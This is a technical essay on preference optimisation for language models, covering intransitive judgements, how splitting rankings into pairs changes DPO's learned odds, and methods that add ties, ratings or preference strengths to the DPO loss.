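Liu and colleagues argue that majority cycles are almost inevitable when there are many responses. If at least three labellers rank the responses by repeated choice, as in the Plackett–Luce model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. A reward model can't match every majority if there is a cycle, so they conclude that reward-based methods can't fully capture human preferences.

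The conclusion is stronger than this model supports. The rankings in the running example also come from repeated choice, and single scores fit them perfectly. Yet three judges drawn from that example would produce a majority cycle among A, B and C about 4 per cent of the time. The cycles come from asking a few judges about many responses, and a reward model that did not fit the cycles would describe the wider population more accurately.

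Chance also complicates the evidence from AI judges. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair among three responses would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Independent judgements drawn from the running example's probabilities for A, B and C would produce one 23 per cent of the time, even though the underlying preferences contain no cycle.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found inconsistent triples on 4 to 8 per cent of prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 21 to 23 per cent with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the latter close to the rate expected from random choices. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three competing models were similar in quality. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, measured rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 for Llama 4 and 15.3 for Gemini 2.5 on long answers. All three agreed with human choices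 68 to 69 per cent of the time.

Chawla and colleagues repeated each comparison to account for chance. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between jokes, victims in traffic dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, with 50 items in each set. They varied the wording and presented each pair in both orders. Suppose every choice reflected one score per item plus independent noise. If A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A would beat C at least as often as A beat B, and at least as often as B beat C. The models broke this rule more than chance would explain in nearly every case, even with the wording and order held fixed.

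Some of the violations were cycles. In the traffic dilemmas, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of consistent rankings often predicted unseen comparisons better than one set of scores. This is the three-voter mechanism inside a single model. Human choices in the same dilemmas also fitted a mixture, with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent.

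Their results on factual questions support the opposing view that cycles are errors. City populations have a true order, so a cycle in a model's answers must include a mistake, and a training method that preserved the cycle would preserve the mistake. Yet it took several rankings to explain the answers of four of the seven models. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the rankings placed Denver third among the 50 cities, while the main one placed it 41st.

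Some developers therefore remove cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes correcting or down-weighting labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model, and *ELSPR* (2025) proposes a way to remove cycles from AI judges' training data. This makes sense for errors like the one about Denver. But if the labels came from people with different priorities, as in the three-voter example, the corrections would create a ranking they never agreed on.

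Averaging can also remove cycles. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall ranking of 20 models after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over many prompts and both presentation orders. This is reassuring for leaderboards, but DPO compares responses to the same prompt, where the inconsistencies occurred.

Evidence about people's preferences between language-model responses is more limited, partly because of how developers build datasets. A cycle can appear only if judges directly compare at least three responses to the same prompt, so a dataset with one pair per prompt can't contain one. Most of the 1.3 million human preferences that Jahan and colleagues collected come from a dataset of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments. Its labels can't form a cycle because each comment has a single score based on votes, and the comment with the higher score wins.

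## What is lost when a ranking is cut into pairs

Preference datasets often start with a ranking of four or more responses to each prompt, which the developer then cuts into pairs for DPO. The choice of pairs determines how much of the ranking is kept. It can also change the preference probabilities, so that the same judges seem to favour response A over response D by 8 to 1 or by 27 to 1.

### Ways to cut a list

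The method that uses the fewest pairs keeps only the best and worst responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a common recipe for training without human annotators: sample five responses from the model, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The training data for SimPO, a variant of DPO, was built this way.

Other datasets pair the best response with a randomly chosen one from the rest. In UltraFeedback Binarized, GPT-4 scored four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response is the winner, and the loser is picked at random from the other three. Asadi and colleagues trained on this dataset and applied the same rule to summaries of Reddit posts.

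According to Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by having labellers rank K responses to a prompt and splitting each ranking into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Rafailov and colleagues also kept every pair for their film reviews. Statisticians call splitting a ranking into pairs rank-breaking, and *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) illustrates it with a ranking of four items and its six pairs. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, also tested a compromise that pairs the best response with each of the others.

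If a judge ranks the four responses A, B, C, D, these methods keep the following orderings:

| Method | Pairs kept | Orderings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A–D | Everything about B and C |
| Best against a random other | One of A–B, A–C and A–D | The other five |
| Best against each other response | A–B, A–C and A–D | The order of B, C and D |
| All pairs | All six | None |

### Six pairs from one ranking

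There are 24 ways to rank four responses, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, of information. One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A label on one pair carries at most one bit. In the running example, some rankings are much more likely than others, so a ranking carries about 3.7 bits on average. A judgement between A and B carries almost a full bit, while one between A and D carries only 0.5 bits because the result is more predictable.

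A pair can contain more information than its label if the developer knows how the pair was chosen. If A and D are the best and worst of the four responses, B and C must lie between them, so only two of the 24 possible rankings remain. The DPO loss can't use this information because it includes only the probabilities of A and D.

Keeping all six pairs preserves the whole order but creates a different problem. The DPO loss treats each pair as a separate observation, so the six pairs together have the likelihood

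0.533 × 0.667 × 0.889 × 0.636 × 0.875 × 0.80 = 0.141.

The Plackett–Luce probability of the same ranking is 0.187. It differs from 0.141 because six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, and 40 of those contain a cycle, which a ranking cannot. In this example, the outcomes with cycles have a total probability of 0.406, which leaves 0.594 for the consistent ones. Dividing 0.141 by 0.594 gives A, B, C, D a probability of 0.237 among the consistent outcomes. This is higher than 0.187, so treating the pairs as independent makes the most likely order look more certain than it is once cycles are excluded.

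The pairs cut from a ranking aren't independent because they share responses. If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C, but the loss counts that third result as new evidence. Under Plackett–Luce, pairs with no response in common, such as A–B and C–D, are independent. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses this property to extract K/2 independent comparisons, rounded down, from a ranking of K items. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) keeps only disjoint pairs when it tests whether two groups rank items alike, because its proofs need independent comparisons.

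The overlap does little harm to the estimated scores. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) explains that one can treat the pairs as Bradley–Terry comparisons, though this ignores the dependence among pairs from the same ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove that, when rewards are linear in known features, fitting the pairs and fitting the full ranking both converge on the true scores. Fitting the full ranking is more efficient in large samples.

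For four equally good responses, fitting the full ranking is only slightly more efficient than fitting all the pairs cut from it. By the standard large-sample formulas, the six pairs from one ranking determine the score differences about as precisely as 3.6 independent comparisons would, and the full ranking raises that to 3.8. A developer who keeps all the pairs therefore loses only about 6 per cent of the information, but would be wrong to count each ranking as six independent labels. Keeping only one pair from each ranking loses much more information.

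### How the choice of pairs changes the odds

Suppose many judges rank A, B, C and D, and their rankings follow a Plackett–Luce model in which A has eight times the weight of D. If the developer keeps all pairs, A beats D in eight rankings out of nine, which gives the correct odds of 8 to 1.

Pairing the best response with one of the other three at random also preserves the odds. A is preferred to D in the pair when A ranks first and the developer draws D, which has probability 0.40 × 1/3. The reverse has probability 0.05 × 1/3. The thirds cancel, leaving odds of 8 to 1.

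If only the best and worst responses in each ranking are paired, the data shows A beating D only when A comes first and D comes last. A comes first with probability 0.40, and D then comes last with probability 0.758, which gives 0.303. For D to beat A, D must come first (0.05) and A must then come last (0.221), which gives 0.011. The odds in A's favor are now about 27 to 1. This method discards most upsets because it keeps one only when the weakest response comes first and the strongest comes last.

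Choosing the top two responses has the opposite effect. A developer might do this to collect difficult comparisons, but D is then included in the pairs only when it ranks unusually well.

| Odds | All pairs, or best against random | Best against worst | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| A over C | 2.0 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| A over D | 8.0 | 27.4 | 1.6 |
| B over C | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
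| B over D | 7.0 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| C over D | 4.0 | 6.4 | 1.2 |

Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, studied this bias for any rule that picks items by their position in a ranking. In their example, three items have weights of 14, 5 and 1. The first beats the third in 93 per cent of full rankings, but in only 76 per cent of their comparisons when the data contain just the top two items of each ranking. They note that choosing the two positions uniformly at random introduces no bias. Both in their example and in the table above, the biased odds still put the items in the right order. A developer who only wants a ranking may therefore not notice the bias, but the policy DPO learns depends on the size of the odds.

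Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the best-against-worst pairs gives shares of about 0.50, 0.37, 0.12 and 0.02 for A to D, instead of 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO would then produce A about 96 per cent of the time, up from 79 per cent. In this example, the cut has much the same effect as lowering β. The developer would not see anything wrong with the fit, because the distorted odds are almost perfectly consistent with a single score per response. The cut also changes which comparisons the data contain. D appears in 79 per cent of the pairs, while only 5 per cent compare A with B, the most evenly matched responses.

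This calculation requires judgements that vary. If one reward model scores each list once, the higher-scoring response always wins, and there are no odds to distort. The choice of pairs then matters because it determines which kinds of response appear as winners and which as losers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give the policy that minimises the DPO loss when winners and losers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, a case that Pukdee and colleagues also analysed:

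π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β).

When β = 1 and the losers come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to π_w, so the trained policy reproduces the distribution of winners.

But a winner and loser from the same ranked list are not independent. In the running example with best against random, A makes up 40 per cent of winners and 20 per cent of losers, while D makes up 5 per cent of winners and about 32 per cent of losers. The formula would give odds of 12.7 to 1 for A over D, but the odds in comparisons between them are 8 to 1. The formula is more reliable for pairs from two separate sources than for pairs cut from one list.

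The formula can also be solved for the losers. With winners drawn from the reference policy, *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives the distribution of losers that would lead DPO to a chosen target policy. For DPO to reach the judges' shares from a uniform reference policy with β = 1, D would have to be the loser in 66 per cent of pairs, C in 16, B in 9 and A in 8. With β = 0.1, the distribution of losers would be almost uniform, from 23 per cent for A to 29 for D, because the exponent of 10 magnifies small differences. However, the developer has to know the target policy to choose the losers, and finding that policy is the purpose of training.

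### The probability that comparisons leave free

However the developer chooses the pairs, the DPO loss constrains only the ratios between the probabilities of responses, so training can make both the winner and the loser less likely and responses that nobody judged more likely.

Asadi and colleagues examine the cause in a revised version of their paper, which renames their method C2-DPO. The penalty in the original RLHF objective covers every response the policy could write. They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to responses in the dataset. Minimising the loss on those responses therefore need not constrain the probabilities of other responses. They also conclude that the winner and the loser are both likely to become less probable.

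The DPO loss allows the winner's probability to fall but doesn't require it. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. A DPO step on one pair raises the winner's number and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the winner's probability always rises. In a language model, responses share parameters, so lowering the loser's probability can also reduce the probability of a winner that resembles it.

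C2-DPO adds a second condition to control the total:

φ(π_θ(w)) + φ(π_θ(l)) = φ(π_ref(w)) + φ(π_ref(l)),

where φ is any function that always increases or always decreases. The two probabilities can't both rise or both fall without breaking the equation. If training also has to make the winner relatively more likely, the winner must rise and the loser must fall.

Asadi and colleagues try two versions. With φ(x) = log x, the product of the winner's and loser's probabilities stays fixed, and with φ(x) = x, their sum does. In the earlier example, the reference policy gave the winner 2 per cent and the loser 1, and the loss required the winner to be 20 times as probable as the loser. The logarithmic version gives them 6.3 and 0.32 per cent, taking the extra probability from other responses. The version with a fixed sum gives them 2.86 and 0.14 per cent. It can never raise the winner above 3 per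 cent, because the two probabilities must add up to 3 per cent.

In training, the constraint becomes a penalty. The logarithmic version adds a multiple of the squared sum of the two implicit rewards, which is large when both are far below zero. Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B on UltraFeedback Binarized and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the results on 200 held-out prompts. All four variants they tried beat DPO, and the logarithmic ones did best.

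However, they also noticed that increasing the winner's probability does not always produce the best model. The best results usually came when some responses outside the data also gained probability. This is plausible, since the winner of a comparison is seldom the best response a model could write. They can't yet say which of those outside responses gain. Pan and colleagues point out that the loss contains no direct signal to promote a good response missing from the comparisons, so any such gain is a side effect of training on other responses.

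*Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded-DPO, which guarantees a minimum probability for the preferred response and makes the loss less sensitive to the rejected one. It outperformed the alternatives in the paper's tests, but the theory covers only one pair per prompt.

Keeping the whole list would still leave the total probability of its responses undetermined, although a list of four fixes three probability ratios where a pair fixes one. Multiplying all the listed probabilities by the same factor adds the same constant to every implicit reward, and this constant cancels in a listwise loss, as it does in a pairwise one. Suppose one policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 40, 35, 20 and 5 per cent, and another gives them 0.04, 0.035, 0.02 and 0.005 per cent. With a uniform reference policy, their listwise losses are identical, although the second policy almost never produces any of the four.

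### Which pairs train better models

Experiments on pair selection mostly measure the trained model's quality, which may not depend on how faithfully the pairs preserve the judges' odds. Zhao, Wang and Yin compared three ways of cutting the same ranked lists into pairs. Each list contained eight responses to one prompt, ranked by a reward model. The table shows the trained models' win rates against the models they started from, averaged over four tests.

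| Model | Best against worst (%) | Best against each other response (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 57.09 | 58.10 | 58.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.38 | 79.23 | 78.25 |

For Mistral, using seven pairs instead of one raised the win rate by almost 12 points, but using all 28 added nothing. The order of the responses below the best one apparently mattered little. The gain from using seven pairs is harder to interpret, because the model was trained on all eight responses to each prompt instead of two, and the extra text could explain it. The best value of β also changed, from 0.01 with one pair to 0.05 with seven or 28.

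When a developer keeps only one pair, the evidence on which response to use as the loser is mixed. *RS-DPO* (2024) reports that pairing the best response with the worst consistently beat pairing it with a random one, and that training with random losers lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The paper attributes this to random losers that were nearly as good as the winners. However, Pan and colleagues describe the same comparison as showing similar performance.

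Xiao and colleagues found that the worst response can also be too bad to be a useful rejected response. When they increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 and kept pairing the best with the worst, performance on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, fluctuated or declined. To find out why, they marked seven positions in each prompt's distribution of reward scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

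The loser that worked best was usually the response two standard deviations below the mean. Pairing it with a winner two standard deviations above the mean gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-corrected win rate of 48.2 per cent, about 3 points better than the usual method. With the same winner and a loser one standard deviation above the mean, the rate was 34.6 per cent. Pairs of the best and worst responses produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests that they were too easy to separate.

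In their practical recipe, Xiao and colleagues take the best of all the samples as the winner and the worst of five random samples as the loser. With 400 samples per prompt, this scored 49.1 per cent, compared with 42.0 per cent when the loser was the worst of all the samples. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the position two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores, however, the worst of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the recipe's success suggests that the loser's exact position isn't critical.

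Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the winner matters more than the quality of the loser or the gap between them. They gave each UltraFeedback prompt five responses of different quality, as scored by a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of those responses. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7 per cent before DPO.

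| Quality of the response that varied | As loser to the best response (%) | As winner over the worst response (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | – | 36.5 |
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Worst | 36.5 | – |

Changing the loser moved the score by 3 points, while changing the winner moved it by almost 11. In another test, the winners stayed the same, and swapping the losers widened the average reward gap from 1.92 to 3.54 but raised the score by only 1.4 points. These results fit those of Xiao and colleagues if losers work about equally well unless they are almost as good as the winner or extremely bad.

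If DPO learns mainly from the winners, it might do little more than imitate them. Pan and colleagues prove that this is approximately true when β is small, the winners are fixed and the losers come from the current policy. In their test on UltraFeedback, DPO of this kind scored 37.6 per cent and imitation of the winners scored 35.8 per cent. Some of the responses came from other models, so the best winners may also have served as examples from a stronger teacher. *Olmo 3* reports a counterexample outside the conditions of the proof, in which imitation hurt and DPO on contrasting pairs helped.

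More complex selection rules are designed to predict which pairs will be useful. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) studies how to choose pairs so that training with a DPO-style loss provably improves the measure the developer cares about. According to the paper, superficial differences in style can dominate the loss when labels are noisy, automatic or based on comparisons between users. A rule based only on rank doesn't prevent this, because the top response may have won on style. But predicting which pairs will be useful may not help much either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active selection with random selection in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new responses to compare, and found that active selection had little advantage.

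## Whether ties and degrees of preference can be restored to a pair

DPO labels each pair 1 or 0, however a developer chooses the pairs. The label omits the strength of the preference, which for two responses is a single number, the gap g in implicit reward that would match the judges' preferences. This gap is 0.13 for A over B and 2.08 for A over D. A developer who knew g for each pair could include it in the loss without adding any responses. Several methods do this, but they differ in how they use g and where they get it.

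### Three ways to use a strength

A soft label replaces 1 and 0 with the preference probabilities, here 0.533 or 0.889 for A, and the loss is then lowest at exactly the gaps just given. With a label of 0.5, the best gap is zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that the ideal policy then keeps the reference policy's odds. The two responses therefore don't become equally likely unless they already were. If the reference policy writes a short answer three times as often as a long one and judges are evenly split, the ideal policy does the same. With β = 0.1, making the two equally likely would take a label of about 0.473 for the short answer, which would misstate the judges' opinion.

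A second approach keeps the hard label and adds an offset. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the loss

L = −log σ(g − Δ), with Δ = α · f(score of winner − score of loser),

where f is an increasing function and α controls the size of the offset. Their method, ODPO, is usually described as requiring a larger gap for a stronger preference. But the offset only slides the DPO loss curve sideways, so the loss still falls as the gap grows, and no finite gap minimises it. What changes is how hard training pushes at a given gap. With offsets of 0.13 and 2.08, the slope at the start is −0.533 for A against B and −0.889 for A against D, instead of −0.5 for both.

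Reward model distillation, which Fisch and colleagues propose, fits the gap by regression:

L = [r(y₁) − r(y₂) − g]².

Here r is a separate reward model. The loss has the same form as the one Whitfill and Slocum use for payments, and it is zero when the implicit rewards differ by exactly as much as the reward model's scores. The order of the two responses doesn't matter, so a developer can train on pairs that nobody has labelled.

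The table compares the losses when each method receives the exact strengths. The last column shows the initial slope for A against D divided by the slope for A against B.

| Loss | Best gap, A over B | Best gap, A over D | Relative initial slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one label | unbounded | unbounded | 1.0 |
| Soft label | 0.13 | 2.08 | 11.7 |
| Offset equal to the log-odds | unbounded | unbounded | 1.7 |
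| Reward model distillation | 0.13 | 2.08 | 15.6 |

Amini and colleagues mostly use the logarithm of the score difference as the offset. It is negative for differences below 1, so it can reduce a pair's effect on training as well as increase it. In one experiment, a sentiment classifier scored film reviews from 0 to 0.5 if they were negative and from 1.5 to 2 if they were positive. Two positive reviews therefore had an offset of −0.69 or less, while a positive and a negative review had one between 0 and 0.69. Much of ODPO's effect in that experiment must have come from training less on near-ties.

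"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" tests its method, ODPO, against DPO by training GPT-2 Large with both methods at 14 values of β and measuring positive sentiment and divergence from the reference policy. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, all the runs that no other run beat on both measures came from ODPO. With 7,500 pairs, two-thirds did. However, the classifier that set the offsets also scored the results, so ODPO training used more information about the test than DPO training did.

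The results were weaker with human scores. On a summarisation task, the offsets came from people's ratings on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries of 100 posts. ODPO beat DPO in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 posts, only the 62 per cent result is clearly better than chance.

### Adding ratings to the labels

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, combine labels with the difference between two responses' ratings, written d here. Their first method, RDPO, uses

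L = −log σ(g − (β/β₁) d),

where a smaller β₁ places more trust in the ratings. This is ODPO's loss with an unscaled rating difference and α = β/β₁, but they derive it by adding the ratings to the reward in the RLHF objective. The derivation shows that preference strength can count twice, once through the frequency of wins and once through the ratings. If β = β₁ and the ratings match the judges' scores exactly, many labels lead to gaps of 0.27 for A over B and 4.16 for A over D, twice the correct values. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, A's share of the output rises from 79 to 94 per cent, the same as if the developer had halved β.

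Their second method, ML-RDPO, avoids double counting by adding a regression term to the ordinary DPO loss:

L = −log σ(g) + (d − g)²/(2V),

where V is the assumed variance of the rating differences. With V = 1 and accurate ratings, a single win for A gives a best gap of 0.51 over B and 2.18 over D. With V = 0.01, the value Viano and colleagues chose for their experiments, the gaps are 0.14 and 2.08. The two terms are separate, so ML-RDPO can also use pairs that have no ratings.

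Ratings are most useful when preferences are strong. Under Bradley–Terry, the lower-scored response wins about once in 150 comparisons when the score difference is 5, and about once in 1,100 when it is 7. It would take hundreds of votes to distinguish these two differences, but one accurate rating could do it. The known error bounds for methods that use only labels grow exponentially with the range of rewards, while the bound for ML-RDPO, which also uses ratings, grows only polynomially when the ratings are accurate.

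The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, and measured win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Of the six combinations of model and benchmark, RDPO did best in three, ML-RDPO in two and RPO in one. RPO turns rating differences into soft labels by matching the model's preference probability to σ(d). Swapping the ratings of 30 per cent of pairs barely affected RDPO at β₁ = 1/10 but hurt it at β₁ = 1/40. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

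These ratings restored lost information, because the dataset's hard labels recorded only which response GPT-4 scored higher, not by how much. But this also means that the labels and ratings were not independent observations, although the derivation of ML-RDPO assumes they are. The benchmark comparison also has a weakness, because DPO and RDPO both ran at β = 0.1 even though RDPO's offset can act like a smaller β. Tuning β separately for DPO would help show how much of the gain came from the ratings.

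### What a forced choice does to a tie

One UltraFeedback prompt asks what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Two responses correctly answer ballet, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5, but the dataset marks one as the winner. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to show how DPO separates equally good responses. Many random labels would average out to a tie, but a single label can't express one. A forced choice also hides whether judges find two responses equal or hold strong but opposite preferences.

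Developers often discard near-ties, as Chen and colleagues note of the Llama 3 team. Statisticians have long had models that include them as a third outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a judge declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α:

P(A beats B) = σ(g − α), P(B beats A) = σ(−g − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. If a and b are the responses' weights, such as 8 and 7 for A and B, then

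P(A beats B) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab)), P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab)),

where ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good responses tie half the time. With those settings, the running example gives:

| Model and pair | A wins | Tie | A loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, A against B | 0.276 | 0.498 | 0.226 |
| Rao–Kupper, A against D | 0.727 | 0.233 | 0.040 |
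| Davidson, A against B | 0.267 | 0.499 | 0.234 |
| Davidson, A against D | 0.546 | 0.386 | 0.068 |

Whether discarding ties is harmless depends on how ties are modelled. In Davidson's model, the odds that A beats D are still 8 to 1 among the remaining judgements. In the Rao–Kupper model, they rise to 18 to 1, so a developer who discarded ties would overestimate A's advantage.

In the tie-aware versions of DPO, the loss for each pair is the negative log probability of its outcome. The loss for a tie is lowest when the gap is zero, which preserves the reference policy's odds, as a 0.5 label does. Under Rao–Kupper, the loss for a win is the DPO loss with a fixed offset of α, so the loss for an isolated win still keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum at any finite gap.

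To test these losses, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model, BLOOMZ-mt, and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the model worse. With the tie-aware losses, the model did about as well as one trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and it stayed closer to the reference policy. A summarisation test gave similar results.

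On new Chinese–English pairs at β = 0.1, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average reward gap of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. It gave one translation a much higher reward in most tied pairs, even though the two had almost equal scores. The Rao–Kupper version reduced the average gap on tied pairs to 0.0 and the standard deviation to 1.3. It also reduced the average gap on clear pairs from 8.2 to 2.9.

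Guo and colleagues propose TODO, which uses the Rao–Kupper formulas with α = 0.5. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, varying the share of ties from 0 to 30 per cent. The table shows average scores on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO (%) | Mistral, TODO (%) | Llama, DPO (%) | Llama, TODO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
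| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO scored higher in every comparison, but its largest lead came on data without ties, where it is just DPO with a fixed offset, so that lead can't come from information about ties. Human votes from Chatbot Arena provide better evidence that ties help. TODO predicted the preferred response with 78.5 per cent accuracy when 17 per cent of the training pairs were ties, and 76.8 per cent when none were. But in the same experiment on UltraFeedback, adding ties lowered its accuracy from 77.2 to 76.4 per cent.

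### Comparing one preference with another

People who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, therefore replace scores with a second comparison, in which a judge decides which of two preferences is stronger. If A's advantage over D is larger than A's advantage over B, the current gap for A over B becomes the offset for A over D:

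L = −log σ(g_strong − g_weak).

Training treats g_weak as fixed because the policy could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. To keep the offset stable, Chittepu and colleagues compute it from a slowly updated copy of the policy and limit it to a set range.

A single judgement that one preference is stronger than another gives only their order, so it can't establish that the gap for A over D is 2.08. But the two preferences may belong to different prompts, so a judge could record that correcting a painkiller dose matters more than improving a café name, which ordinary comparisons can't express. With enough of these judgements, a developer can also estimate the relative sizes of the gaps. MACBETH, a decision-making method from 1994, builds numerical scales from qualitative judgements of this kind.

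In the first experiment, the researchers derived these second comparisons from UltraFeedback's scores, using two for each preference in the dataset. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and compared it with a DPO-trained version, using a reward model as the judge. The new method won 62.4 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for using the score differences directly as offsets and 54.9 per cent for a fixed offset of 1. The second comparisons contained less information than the scores, so their slight advantage must come from how training used them, perhaps because random pairing made strong preferences appear more often.

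Giving every preference equal representation raised the model's accuracy at identifying the preferred response to 80.0 per cent, from 71.2 for DPO, but its win rate fell to 57.8 per cent. The model had learned more of the weak preferences at the expense of the strong ones, which made its responses worse.

A second experiment used new judgements from GPT-4.1 mini on 5,000 preferences. The method won 62.2 per cent of comparisons with DPO, against 56.9 per cent for offsets based on the original scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its length-corrected win rate was 11.1 per cent, against 10.4 per cent for the score-based offsets and 7.7 per cent for DPO. The error ranges of the first two overlapped. Direct comparisons of preferences can therefore work about as well as numerical scores, although a language model made the judgements here.

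### Separating strength from noise

Even perfect knowledge of the preference probabilities leaves strength ambiguous if some prompts produce noisier judgements than others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the score difference by a noise scale q that depends on the prompt:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/q).

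A difference of 0.13 with q = 1 and a difference of 0.27 with q = 2 both give a preference probability of 0.533.

Khorasani and colleagues add annotators' labels of preference strength and learn q from the prompt. They replace the gap g in the DPO loss with either g/q − m or (g − m)/q, where m is the margin assigned to a strength label. Suppose m = 2.08 for A over D. In the first version, doubling q from 1 to 2 raises the gap needed to reach the margin from 2.08 to 4.16. In the second, the gap needed stays at 2.08, and q affects only how sharply the loss changes around that value.

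Strength labels don't always determine the noise scale q, even when the margins are known exactly. For the second version, the researchers prove that the comparisons for a prompt determine q only if the margins can't be written as differences between one number per response. If A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2, assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C fits the margins, so q remains unknown. If A beats C by 3 instead, no such numbers exist and q can be determined. So q can't be determined from perfectly consistent margins or from a single pair, which is all that most prompts in their data have.

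Their practical solution is a small network that predicts q, between 1/2 and 2, from features of the prompt. They fit it using reward gaps from auxiliary policies that had not trained on that prompt. They acknowledge that the result may reflect errors in those policies as well as uncertainty among annotators.

With Llama 3.1 8B, a version of the method won 68.0 per cent of comparisons with DPO on one set of 400 prompts and 65.3 per cent on another of 800. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 21.6 per cent, compared with 16.4 for DPO. This version also divides each response's log-ratio by its length, so these results don't show how much the strength labels or the learned noise scale contributed.

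### When the strength comes from the same labels

Ratings, human strength judgements and explicit ties record more than which response won. A reward model trained on hard labels adds no such information, because its score differences are calculated from the labels DPO would have used anyway. If the data contain one win for A over B and one for A over D, the reward model can learn that the second win was clearer only by generalising from other examples.

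Such a reward model can still help, because it may be larger than the policy or its pretraining may have made it better at recognizing good responses. It also gives the policy finite targets, as in RLHF. But those targets aren't necessarily correct, because the size of the reward model's score differences, like the size of DPO's gaps, may depend on how long training lasted.

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summary preferences with a deliberate length bias. An oracle reward model first chose the better summary in each pair. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Distilling a reward model trained on the same biased set beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most 50 per cent of the time or more than 60 per cent.

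When shorter summaries usually won in the training pairs, an ensemble of five reward models did even better. The researchers had trained each model on a subset with a different length bias, and the policy often ended up closest to a model with the opposite bias to the policy's own training data. The added information comes from the researchers' knowledge that length was misleading, not from how strongly the judges preferred one summary.

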